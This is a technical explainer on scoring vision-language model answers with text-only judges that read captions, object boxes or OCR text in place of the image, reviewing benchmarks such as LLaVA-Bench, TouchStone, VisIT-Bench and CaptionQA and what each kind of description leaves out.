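# Scoring answers about images with text-only judges: captions, labels and other descriptions in place of the image

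## How a judge that cannot see comes to score answers about images

A text-only judge can grade vision-language models, which take images (or video frames) and text as input and write text. A person or a model first describes the image in words, as a caption, a list of objects or some other text. A model that accepts only text then reads the question, the description and the answer, and returns a score. Developers use these scores to rank models, select training data and train new models to score higher. The method dates to 2023, when the version of GPT-4 available to outsiders accepted only text. People still use it, although many strong models now read images directly.

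### The parts

Many vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open example. In LLaVA, an encoder called CLIP turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, and a trained matrix converts each feature into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the converted features then act as extra tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of the text. Without the encoder and the matrix, an ordinary text model remains, which cannot take a picture as input. Text-only judges are models of this kind.

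Developers teach a model which answers people like by collecting preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question with one marked as better. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 pairs for conversations about images, at a cost of $3,000. Crowdworkers looked at the image and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, meaning statements the image does not support. If neither answer had any, they chose the more helpful one.

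A reward model learns from such pairs to give any single answer a number. Developers usually make one by adding a small layer to a language model, so that it puts out a score r instead of the next word. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

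P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then lowers the pairwise loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

If the better answer is two points ahead, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning and the loss is about 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is about 2.13. If the scores are equal, the model gives each answer a 50% chance.

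A language-model judge does not go through this training. It is a general language model prompted with the question, one or two answers and grading instructions, and its reply contains the verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt of this kind, which tells the judge to give a short explanation and then a letter for the winner or a tie, and not to favour an answer for its length or position. Lambert adds that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained ones on tests built for reward models.

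In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference pairs, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

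Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They started from the policy that would be optimal under the penalised objective and worked backwards to the reward it implies:

r(q, a) = β log(π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)) + a term that depends only on q

Here π is the policy's probability of giving answer a to question q, π₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the last term cancels in the pairwise loss. The loss then needs only the two models' probabilities, so the policy can train on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). If DPO uses a judge, the judge decides before training which answer in each pair counts as better.

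### Two steps, and what follows from them

A text reward model or a text-only language-model judge has no input for an image I, so the pipeline works in two steps. A describer T, which may be a person, a dataset or a model, maps the image to a description d = T(I). The judge then returns a score s(q, d, a) for answer a to question q. Put together, the score is

s(q, T(I), a)

and the image enters only through T. Suppose two images have the same description, T(I₁) = T(I₂). Then s(q, T(I₁), a) = s(q, T(I₂), a) for every question and every answer. The judge's skill plays no part in this argument. A judge that samples its verdicts may return different scores on different runs, but the odds of each score are the same for both images. And if it prefers answer A to answer B for the first image, it has the same preference for the second, even where the second image makes B the right answer.

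Suppose a photo shows four red mugs on a shelf with a price tag of 4.50, and its description is "a shelf with several red mugs and a price tag". Someone asks how many mugs there are and what they cost. Answer A gives four mugs at 4.50. Answer B gives five mugs at 5.40, in smoother prose.

The deciding fact is the fact about the image that makes one answer better than the other. Here it is the number of mugs together with the figure on the tag, and the description gives neither. "Several" could mean four or five, so the judge has no ground for choosing A. A very careful judge would call a tie, which is a difference of zero in the pairwise model. A less careful judge would prefer B for its prose. If the photo instead showed five mugs at 5.40 and got the same description, the scores would be the same, but the less careful judge would be right to prefer B.

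Among all the photos that the describer would turn into that one sentence and for which either A or B is correct, let p be the share for which A is correct. A judge that always chooses A is right for a share p of these photos, and one that always chooses B is right for 1 − p. No judge that reads only this sentence can do better on average than the larger of the two. A stronger language model might guess better which is larger, but only a different description can raise this limit.

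The describer can also get things wrong, as well as leave them out. If it writes "five red mugs", the judge now has a reason to choose B. In *Prometheus-Vision*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) identify the way these errors carry over to the judge as a weakness of the two-step pipeline, along with the additional model calls it needs, and argue for judges that read the image directly.

The evaluation in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives its judge a caption of every image that the tested model received. Of these images, 4,751 are blank and share one caption, which does no harm because they do not differ in anything that matters. For the other 14,589, a vision-language model wrote a noun phrase of at most twelve words naming the kind of image and its main subject. Its instructions ruled out findings, diagnoses and any reading of text in the picture. Such a caption can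 help a judge detect that an answer about a chest X-ray belongs to a different picture, but it deliberately omits details such as the figure on a price tag.

A judge does not need to see the image when the question does not depend on it. Liu and colleagues found such cases in ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some of which come with pictures. Whenever LLaVA and a text-only GPT-4 gave different answers, they prompted GPT-4 again with both answers and let it decide, without any description of the image. Accuracy rose from 90.92% for LLaVA alone to 92.53%. It rose even on the questions with an image, from 88.00% to 88.99%, because, according to Liu and colleagues, some of those questions do not need their picture.

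### Where the practice came from

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement of March 2023, the model could take images as well as text, but the public could not use the image input. OpenAI was still preparing it with a single partner, and developers who got access could make text-only requests.

A month later, Liu and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to write training dialogues about pictures it could not receive. They took photos from COCO, a public collection in which people have captioned the photos and drawn boxes around the objects, and sent GPT-4 the captions and boxes. For a photo of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage, GPT-4 received five captions and a list of boxes, each with an object's name and four coordinates, such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]". According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), which uses LLaVA as its worked example, they sent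 both because GPT-4 could make sense of coordinates, which the ChatGPT of the time did poorly, and because captions and boxes often complement each other. For the invented mugs, a list of boxes would give the count but not the price.

Given a few hand-written examples, GPT-4 and ChatGPT produced 158,000 training samples from such annotations: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. The answers were meant to sound as if the assistant were looking at the picture. Sun and colleagues later trained on this data and found that some samples did not match the images and that automatic filters could not easily remove them.

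The same team then used the text-only GPT-4 as a judge for a benchmark called LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each question from a textual description of the image, and the model under test answered the same question from the image itself. GPT-4 then received the question, the description and both answers, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explained its ratings. The benchmark reports the tested model's rating as a percentage of the reference answer's rating.

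LLaVA-Bench has two parts. The first has 90 questions about 30 COCO photos, with captions and boxes as the description, and LLaVA scored 85.1% on it. The second, "In-the-Wild", has 60 questions about 24 images of many kinds, including memes and sketches, for which Liu and colleagues supplied highly detailed descriptions curated by hand. For a photo of an open fridge, one question asks for the brand of the blueberry yogurt, and the description lists one of the small yogurt cups as Fage blueberry, so a careful judge can score the answer without seeing the photo. LLaVA scored 67.3% on this part, against 38.1% for BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model.

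Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade one fixed set of LLaVA's answers three times, and the overall result was 66.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3. This is good evidence that the grading is repeatable, but not that the grades are right, since a judge that lacks a fact it needs to grade an answer can make the same mistake each time.

The reference answers were also easier to beat than intended. Liu and colleagues meant them as an approximate upper bound, because GPT-4 wrote them from the true description. By September 2023 Sun and colleagues had a model, trained with RLHF, that scored 110.1% on the reasoning questions in the COCO half, meaning the judge rated its answers above GPT-4's own. The model may well have reasoned better. But Sun and colleagues also observed that models trained with RLHF write longer answers, that automated judges might favour these, and that longer answers from vision-language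 models tend to contain more hallucinations. A judge with only captions and boxes would miss many of these hallucinations.

The restriction that led to this practice ended within the year. In September 2023 OpenAI announced in its *GPT-4V(ision) system card* (2023) that it was making image input broadly available, and in November it let developers send images to GPT-4 Turbo through its API. Some researchers who had worked from descriptions switched at once. *To See is to Believe* (2023), from the same month, presents a training set that GPT-4V wrote while looking at the images, and argues that textual descriptions limit how well a model learns to see fine detail.

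### Why people still do it

The most common reason given for using a text-only judge is that it needs less computation. A vision-language model takes in an image as a long run of tokens, and an image-reading judge has to process them again for each answer it grades. A description is shorter and can be reused for every answer about that image, so the savings add up when a policy produces thousands of answers in training. *VisionThink* (2025), which trains a model with a text-only judge, gives this reason and a second one, that language models judged more accurately and hallucinated less than vision-language models. Its judge compares each answer with the correct answer in text and returns 1 for a match or 0 for a miss. Users checked 1,000 cases and found no misjudgments. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a separate question, whether scores based on a caption agree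 with people's judgments, by having judges work with the image, without it, and with a GPT-4V description in its place.

Developers have also trained and compared text reward models for longer than multimodal ones, and there are more ways to test them. Lambert's list of recent reward-model benchmarks has nine entries under its two text-only headings, on subjects from general chat to mathematics and typos, and four under its multimodal heading. A team that already has a good text reward model can apply it to images by adding a describer, without collecting new preference data.

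Another reason is that human annotations already exist. People have written five captions for each COCO photo, and rationales for the answers in A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images. Sun and colleagues wanted to use this material because the usual remedy for a weak reward model, repeatedly collecting fresh human preferences, is expensive. They added the captions or rationales to the input of their reward model, which, unlike a text-only judge, also receives the image.

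In some pipelines, it is useful that the judge cannot see the image. During training in *SafeCap* (2026), the policy writes a caption for a frozen text-only model, which is told that it cannot see the image and must answer from the description alone. One language-model judge then scores the answer from 0 to 5 for how well it meets the legitimate needs behind the question, and another scores it for risk. If the answering model could see the image, it could make up for a poor caption, and the score would no longer measure the caption.

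## Choosing the text that stands in for the image

In the mug example, a list of objects would have settled only the count, and a transcription of the tag only the price. Every kind of description has similar gaps, and a builder can predict most of them from how people or programs produce the description.

### Annotations that datasets already have

Short human captions are free where a dataset includes them, as COCO does, but for other images someone has to pay to have them written. Sun and colleagues used COCO's five captions per photo in their reward model. A one-sentence caption usually names the main subject and what it is doing, which leaves little room for details such as the number of mugs, the writing on a tag or a cup at the edge of the frame. Five captions cover more than one does, because different people mention different things, but all five tend to start from the same main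 subject.

Object lists with box coordinates convey position and number, which captions convey badly. The four coordinates GPT-4 received for the person in the garage photo are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box, as fractions of the image's width and height, so the person stands between 68% and 77% of the way across the picture. A judge can compare these numbers to work out which of two objects is further left, and count boxes to check how many people there are. Boxes give no colours, actions, facial expressions or writing, and they indicate depth poorly, since a person in front of a car and a person behind it can have much the same boxes. COCO's annotators also marked only 80 kinds of object. If the list has no dog, there is probably no dog in the image, but lamps are not among the 80, so the list can't show whether there is a lamp. People drew COCO's boxes by hand. An object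 detector can draw them for new images with little effort, though it makes some errors of its own.

A scene graph extends the list with attributes and relations, such as "mug, red, on shelf". In *QG-CoC*, Kao, Hsu and colleagues (2025) had models write a scene graph of each image before answering questions about several images at once. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 63.3% to 60.9% on one benchmark and from 70.8% to 70.4% on another, even though the model still had the images. Kao and colleagues suspect that scene graphs contain too much detail irrelevant to the question.

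A human rationale, like those in A-OKVQA, is a person's explanation of why an answer is right. It normally contains the deciding fact, since the writer needed that fact to justify the answer, but little else. If an answer gets the question right but also mentions a teapot that isn't in the image, the judge can't detect the error from the rationale. Each rationale also serves only one question and takes more thought to write than a caption.

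A human reference answer is an even narrower stand-in for the image. *VisProve* (2026), which covers questions about scientific documents, has GPT-5.6 Luna judge answers from only the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, without the document pages or any evidence from them. The judge gives a whole number from 0 to 5 for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the reference, on 50 of the 409 test questions. This is a sound way to grade questions with one right answer, and reference answers take little extra work if the dataset was built around them. But the judge measures closeness to the reference, so it cannot tell whether details an answer adds are true. For a request such as "write a poem about this picture", the reference is also only one of many good replies.

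### Text read off the page

For receipts, forms, screenshots and reports, the natural description is the text they contain, which optical character recognition (OCR) software can extract cheaply. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by using this text instead of the image. They gave four commercial models OCR text, page images or both, and asked questions about two collections: a company's support articles, which are short and full of screenshots, and a public set of longer PDFs. They kept the prompt and grading the same throughout.

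When the models received only the pages that contained the evidence, average accuracy on the support articles was 61% from text, 71% from images and 73% from both. On the public PDFs it was 56%, 66% and 66%. Text cost $0.61 per 100 questions and images cost $0.91. When the models received whole documents, text cost $1.48 and images cost $2.78. Text did better than images on a minority of questions. Exactly one of the two was right on 19% to 25% of questions, depending on the model and collection.

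These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that reads only the OCR text lacks the same information. Pottanigari and colleagues do not separate the accuracy lost by leaving out layout and pictures from the accuracy lost through OCR mistakes. Annotators labelled 93.6% of the questions on the support articles as needing visual evidence, so the gap would probably be smaller for plain prose.

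Of everything on a page, OCR text loses layout most predictably. Suppose a form has two boxes side by side, "Date received" and "Date shipped", and someone has filled in only the second, with 9 May. OCR that reads line by line turns this into "Date received Date shipped 9 May". A form with 9 May in the first box instead produces the same text, so no judge can tell from it whether the goods have shipped. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested five small open-weight language models on extracting fields and their values from forms and receipts. According to Anvari, flattening a page into text removes the spatial cues that tie a field to its value, and the problem is worst for forms, where the two can be far apart. OCR also splits words, changes digits and shuffles the reading order.

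Anvari compared clean text with the output of three OCR programs. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on clean text was not the best on OCR text. Someone choosing a text-only judge for documents should therefore test the candidates on real OCR output.

*Problem Solved?* (2025) keeps some of the layout by attaching rounded page coordinates to each piece of text. This would distinguish the two forms above, because the coordinates would place "9 May" under one heading or the other. However, it makes the prompt longer and requires the judge to reason about coordinates. Charts are harder. OCR recovers the title, axis labels, legend and any printed numbers, but if the bars have no numbers on them, their heights are missing from the text, even when the labels have coordinates.

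### TouchStone: detailed annotations by hand

In 2023 two groups had people write new descriptions with a text-only judge in mind. For *TouchStone*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 908 questions about images from the open world, and people wrote and checked a detailed annotation of each image. The questions cover 27 subtasks in five categories:

| Category | Share of questions | Examples of subtasks |
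|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 44.1% | objects, attributes, landmarks, celebrities, text, emotions |
| Comprehension | 29.6% | charts, memes, maths problems, artistic style |
| Basic description | 15.3% | simple and detailed descriptions |
| Storytelling | 7.4% | poems, stories, emails, advertisements |
| Several images | 3.6% | comparing or summarising images |

An annotation can run to a full paragraph. One describes dark red beef on two pieces of paper on a wooden table, with labels for the direction of the grain and where to slice, and rosemary, coarse salt and black pepper around them. The question was how to cut the beef. GPT-4 gave an 8 to an answer that said to cut perpendicular to the grain. It gave a 5 to an answer that recommended smaller pieces and mentioned a ruler drawn on the meat, pointing out that the image description doesn't mention a ruler.

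Bai and colleagues scored models much as LLaVA-Bench does. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from the annotation, then used the annotation to rate both that answer and the tested model's answer from 1 to 10. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so GPT-4 rated each pair twice, once in each order, and Bai and colleagues averaged the two scores. A model's final score is its average over all the questions. Qwen-VL scored highest of the seven models, and several of its developers also worked on TouchStone.

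The check against human ratings used 600 answers, from three models of differing quality on 200 of the questions. Three people rated each answer, a fourth stepped in when they disagreed, and the majority rating counted as correct. GPT-4's judgments matched the majority 72.2% of the time, while the human ratings had a consistency of 78.4%. That gap is small for a judge that never saw the images, but agreement was highest on basic recognition and lower for the better models. Bai and colleagues concluded that stronger models need a stronger judge, and today's vision-language models are far stronger than the three they checked.

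They also used the annotations to measure hallucination. Each model described the images, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how much of its description did not appear in the annotation. InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL had the best scores, partly because they wrote less. This test counts anything missing from the annotation as invented, so a model loses points for correctly noticing something the annotator skipped. GPT-4's objection to the ruler on the beef was very likely right, but it also relied on the annotator to have mentioned any ruler in the image. Even a careful annotator leaves things out, and one who does not know what people will ask has to guess which things matter.

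### VisIT-Bench: captions written for the instruction

In *VisIT-Bench*, Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed annotators the instruction so that they didn't have to guess which details to include in the caption. The benchmark has 592 instructions in 70 families, including gardening tips, paper folding and catchy titles. Twenty-five of the families come from existing datasets, and 10 involve several images. Crowdworkers paid $18 an hour invented the new instructions, found an image for each and wrote an instruction-conditioned caption, which had to be detailed enough for someone to carry out the instruction from the text alone. For example, the caption covers ramps and obstacles if a user asks whether a shop is accessible to wheelchairs, and lists the exact colours if the question is about the colours of some sweets.

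GPT-4 then wrote a response from each caption, and the crowdworkers checked it against the image. They accepted 91.5% of the responses for single images and 63.0% for several images. When a response was wrong, they judged whether the caption or GPT-4 was at fault, and they blamed the caption in 3.6% of the single-image cases and 6.0% of the multi-image cases. So even a person who knows the question and can see the image will occasionally leave out something a text-only reader needs. Bitton and colleagues removed every case with a wrong response, so the benchmark is cleaner than the output of a pipeline without this check would be.

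They also tried replacing the human captions with general ones from BLIP-2 on 150 of the single-image instructions. GPT-4 followed 91% of the instructions correctly from the human captions and 31% from the BLIP-2 captions. This is weaker evidence that captions should be written for the question than people often assume, because the comparison also replaced a person with a 2023 captioning model that writes a brief, general sentence.

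The judge in VisIT-Bench is also GPT-4. It receives the caption, the instruction and two responses, reasons step by step and names the better one. Each pair goes through twice, in both orders. Bitton and colleagues turn the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which the chance that model a beats model b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section with a different unit. Multiplying an Elo difference by ln(10)/400 gives the difference in reward. In the human comparisons, the GPT-4 responses that the crowdworkers had verified were rated 1223 and LLaVA 1085, a gap that corresponds to a 69% chance of the GPT-4 response winning.

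To test the judge, Bitton and colleagues took 690 pairs of model responses, each with votes from five people. All five agreed on 336 pairs, and GPT-4 picked the same response as they did on 93% of those (94% in the paper's introduction). Older automatic measures, which compare a response's wording with a reference, matched people at most 80% of the time, and picking the longer response matched them 60% of the time. Giving GPT-4 the verified reference as well slightly lowered its agreement with people. GPT-4 also ranked the seven human-rated systems in the same order as people did.

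The 93% covers the easier half of the pairs, so it isn't comparable to TouchStone's 72.2%, which covers all the sampled answers. There was also some sign of bias. LLaMA-Adapter-v2 beat the verified GPT-4 responses 27% of the time according to people and 14% according to the GPT-4 judge, though the two figures come from different sets of matches. Of the six single-image models that people had rated, four did worse against the verified responses under the GPT-4 judge, and two did better by less than two points. Bitton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 prefers responses that resemble its own, and they warn that models trained on its output may have an unfair advantage.

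### Long captions written by a model

Hiring people to write captions is slow, so most pipelines now use a vision-language model to write them. *CaptionQA* (2025) has typical prompts for a very long, detailed caption and for a very short one. A long caption takes one model call per image and covers the setting, the main objects, their colours and what is going on. Developers have done the same for video, using GPT-4V to caption the clips.

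Longer captions can still miss small objects. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) had four vision-language models describe COCO photos in detail and then answer two questions about each photo, with their own caption next to the image. One question was about the whole scene and the other about an object that filled less than 5% of the picture. For one model, the caption raised accuracy on the scene questions from 63.5% to 67.4% but lowered it on the detail questions from 68.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy on the detail questions fell because the captions left out smaller objects more often. It rose by 5 to 7 points when the caption mentioned the object in the question and fell by 10 to 15 when it did not.

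In one of their examples, the question is about the colour of the cap on a milk jug. The caption describes the scene but doesn't mention the cap, and the model answers wrongly although it can see the cap. A text-only judge cannot see the cap, so it depends on the caption to include it. One possible remedy is to caption enlarged parts of the image as well as the whole, because vision-language models often recognise fine details better in a crop. *Describe, Don't Ask* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) builds its training method on that effect.

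### One caption for every question, or a new one each time

The describer can write one general caption for all the questions about an image, or process the image again and write a specific caption for each question. Question-specific captions are shorter: Kao and colleagues measured an average of 349 tokens for detailed captions and 169 for detailed captions guided by the question. At those lengths, the describer writes more text in total with question-specific captions once an image has three or more questions. But the judge reads the caption again with every answer, so if a policy produces eight answers to a question, the judge reads about 2,800 tokens of general caption or 1,350 of question-specific caption. Which kind takes less computation depends on the number of questions per image and answers per question.

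*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) provides the best evidence on accuracy because the same model wrote all the captions. GPT-4o captioned the images in Brazilian university entrance exams, once without the question and once with it, and 18 language models then answered 610 questions from the text alone. DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.1% with the general captions, 73.9% with the question-specific ones and 66.8% with no caption. Eleven of the 18 models did better with the question-specific captions, six with the general ones, and one tied. The two kinds of caption never differed by more than three points, and the question-specific ones were about half as long. Most of the smaller models did better with the shorter captions, perhaps because they have more trouble finding the relevant part of a long one. The scores without captions show that many of the questions did not need their image, which leaves less room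 for any caption to make a difference.

Kao and colleagues tested three choices with questions about several images: a detailed caption or a single sentence, a separate caption for each image or one for the whole set, and captions written with or without the question. Averaged over the other settings, detailed captions gained 0.3 to 2.2 points over single sentences, separate captions gained between −0.2 and 2.1 over one for the set, and captions written with the question gained 0.4 to 2.0 over those written without it. The answering models also had the images, so a weak caption mattered less to them than it would to a text-only judge. Still, both studies found only small gains from showing the describer the question, much smaller than the 60-point gap between VisIT-Bench's human captions and BLIP-2's. I expect most of that gap came from BLIP-2.

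Showing the describer the question also brings risks. The describer may put its own answer in the caption, which *Seeing with You* (2026) calls answer shortcutting. That paper trains a single model both to write captions and to solve problems with their help, and gives a caption no reward if a checking model finds the answer in it. In a judging pipeline, the describer's guess would become an unverified reference answer. The describer can also misread the question. Kao and colleagues sorted 120 errors made with their own method, which breaks the question into parts and captions the images for each part, and found that a third began with a misreading of the question.

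A describer that is given the question may accept a false premise in it. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models with questions about objects that were not in the picture, such as where the magazine was in a photo that contained only a newspaper. The models detected that the object was missing 73% of the time on average when it was chosen at random, but only 44% of the time when it resembled something in the photo. Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the detection rate from 61% to 40% for the five models tested both ways. The benchmark tested answers rather than captions, but a describer is the same kind of model and would read the same false premise. If its caption places the magazine on the table, the judge will score the answer that accepted the mistake above the one that corrected it.

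A general caption avoids this, because its prompt does not mention a magazine. Shen and colleagues offer an option between general captions and tailored questions, a set of eleven prompts that is the same for every image. One prompt asks for a general description, and the others ask for details such as the colour of a small part, the exact text, a count of some repeated item, or what is on a given side of an object. None of them names a particular object. The prompts were designed for training vision-language models, not for judging. Models trained with them did better than models trained on tailored questions, on average across eight tests of fine detail. A judge using the same list would need the same number of prompts for each image and would get much of what general captions leave out, though a prompt to count a repeated item can still produce errors when the image has none.

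Question-specific captions cover little beyond the question, which matters most for long answers. A long answer about the mugs may also describe the wallpaper, which the caption may not mention. For open-ended answers, it is safer to give the judge a general caption as well. For short answers to known questions, the specific caption is usually enough, provided that something checks the question's premise.

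| Question about | Description that suits it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | Object list, if the annotators looked for that kind of object | Silence means nothing for kinds of object outside the list |
| Counting | Boxes, one per object, or a caption written to give the count | Crowds and overlapping objects |
| Colour | Question-specific caption, or a fixed prompt about colours | General captions skip small parts |
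| Position | Boxes with coordinates | Depth: what is in front and what is behind |
| Reading text | OCR text with coordinates | Wrong digits, and values cut off from their fields |
| Charts | The data behind the chart, or a question-specific caption that gives the values | OCR alone loses bar heights and the shape of lines |
| Humour or mood | Detailed human annotation of pose, expression, setting and any text | A caption that names the mood has already answered the question |

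## Measuring what the description leaves out

A builder can test a description before any judge reads it by writing questions about the image and giving them to a text-only model along with the description. If the model can work out, for example, that there are four mugs and that they cost 4.50, the description contains those facts. A vision-language model then answers the same questions from the image, and the difference between the two models' accuracies is a rough measure of what the description left out.

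Comparing answers from the description with answers from the image gives only a rough figure for what the description leaves out, because the answering model changes as well as the input. A wrong answer from the description can mean that the description omits the fact, that it states the fact incorrectly, or that the text-only model misread a correct sentence.

A third run, with neither image nor description, shows how much of the accuracy comes from the questions alone. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on nine benchmarks with the image, with a caption from one fixed captioning model, and with no useful picture. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, the models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it, so even a caption that lost everything would score nearly as well as the image. On CountBench, which asks how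 many of something a photo contains, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 9.5% without the image, so a poor caption could lower the score much more.

The model did much worse with captions than with images on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured solids. In one scene, a small yellow cube is partly hidden behind another cube. The caption describes the yellow cube as an object that is hard to identify but "appears cylindrical or rounded". When asked for the object's shape, the model answered "cube" from the image and "cylinder" from the caption.

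Lucky guesses also raise multiple-choice scores. If the description settles a share s of the questions and the model guesses evenly among K options on the rest, its accuracy is

A = s + (1 − s)/K, so s = (A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

An accuracy of 75% on four-option questions therefore means that the description settled about 67% of them. On yes/no questions, 75% means only half.

### CaptionQA

*CaptionQA* (2025) is the largest test of this kind discussed here, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. It has about 50 questions per image, compared with one or two in most benchmarks, so it checks many more facts about each picture. The images come from four domains: natural photos, documents, e-commerce pages, and "embodied AI", meaning scenes in which a robot might have to act.

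The developers and outside experts listed the kinds of information that practical tasks in each domain need, 69 in all, such as an object's colour, what is inside what, or whether a table has headers. Three OpenAI models wrote questions about each image for each kind. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then tried every question ten times without the image, and the developers dropped those it got right at a rate higher than a threshold set slightly above chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions from the images. If they disagreed with each other or with the recorded answer, or flagged a question as unsuitable, a person reviewed it.

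Each vision-language model under test captions the images without seeing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B answers from the captions. Every question except the yes/no ones has an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption." A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and choosing the extra option scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four ordinary options that is 0.30, slightly above the 0.25 average for guessing, so a caption that omits a fact scores better than one that gets it wrong. Given an empty caption, Qwen2.5-72B chose the extra option 92.6% of the time and guessed on the rest.

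The table gives the loss from image to caption, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Natural photos | Documents | E-commerce | Embodied AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

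The strong proprietary models lost between 9.2 and 16.4 points. GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, so the questions are not hard for a model that can see. Its figures should be read with some caution, because it also helped write and check the questions. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably lose less.

In *CaptionQA*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered questions from the images, but 17.2 points apart when scored on their captions. A team that chose its describer by accuracy on image questions would have missed this difference. The abstract reports that models nearly identical on ordinary image questions differ by up to 32% in the usefulness of their captions, but that figure compares GPT-5 with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were already about 9 points apart on the images.

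Every model in the table lost most on embodied AI. All of them lost least on e-commerce except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost slightly less on documents. For finer categories, only the scores from captions are available, averaged over all 24 models tested. Because a strong model can answer nearly all the questions from the images, a low score here mostly reflects information lost in captioning. The lowest scores were for spatial relations in photos (62.8%), the layout of documents (64.7%), the identity, state and position of objects in embodied scenes (65.3%), and attributes such as colour and material in photos (69.0%). The highest were for the setting in which a product appears (86.5%) and what the product is for (86.3%). No model's caption led to the right answer on whether the canopy above a scooter was open or closed. Every model's caption was good enough to tell that a certain room was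 indoors.

The extra "cannot answer" option also helps to separate missing facts from false ones. For documents, with a prompt that asked for a very long caption, the reader answered 89.1% of the questions correctly from GPT-5's captions and chose "cannot answer" on 3.1%, which leaves about 8% wrong. With LLaVA-OneVision-7B's captions, the figures were 52.4%, 32.9% and about 15%. The weaker model's captions left out far more and misled the reader about twice as often, though some of the wrong answers will be the reader's own mistakes.

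Asking for more detail helps only up to a point. Captions of about 20 words did badly. The instruction "Describe this image in detail" produced captions of a little over 300 words and raised accuracy by an average of 34 points. Asking for a very long caption added about 150 words but less than half a point. The developers also tried a prompt that listed all the kinds of information to include. It produced the longest captions, but accuracy was lower than with the very long captions in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average, because the models tended to fill in the list like a form. Shen and colleagues' fixed prompts avoid the long list by asking for one kind of detail at a time.

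A team whose images are unlike these can build its own version. The developers estimate that adding a domain with about 150 images and 10,000 questions takes $40 to $60 in API fees, three to four hours on one GPU and about a day of an expert's time. They also found that using only 30 to 50 images per domain gave almost the same ranking of models as the full set. A set that small is enough to reject a bad describer, but probably not to choose between two good ones.

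### Three quarters right from captions alone

A result from the same year looks much more favourable to captions. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL write captions for ViRL39K, a set of mostly science and mathematics questions with images. A text-only reasoning model then answered from the captions. Its accuracy was 66.1% with captions from the 3B model (three billion parameters), 70.4% with the 7B, 75.1% with the 32B and 75.3% with the 72B. Tu and colleagues conclude that good captions can give a reasoning model enough information to reason from.

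This is compatible with a loss of 9 to 16 points, because the 75% is an accuracy, not a loss. Without the accuracy of a comparable model on the same images, we can't tell how much the captions reduced accuracy. The 32B model's captions did about as well on CaptionQA, scoring 81.2%, including partial credit for "cannot answer".

Tu and colleagues also tested under easier conditions. Their captioner receives the question along with the image, and they prompt it to write whatever the answer requires. CaptionQA's describers are not given the questions. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, since other studies found small gains from showing the describer the question. The kind of question probably matters more. A geometry problem may need three lengths and an angle, which fit in one sentence, whereas CaptionQA asks about some 50 different things in each image. CaptionQA also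 removed questions that a model could answer without the image. ViRL39K was not run without captions, so it is unclear how many of the 75% needed them.

Going from 32B to 72B added only 0.2 points. The remaining errors may have come from the reasoning model rather than the captions, but checking this would require a run with the images.

ViRL39K is the better guide for building a judge of short answers to questions known in advance, while CaptionQA is the better guide for long answers that describe the scene.

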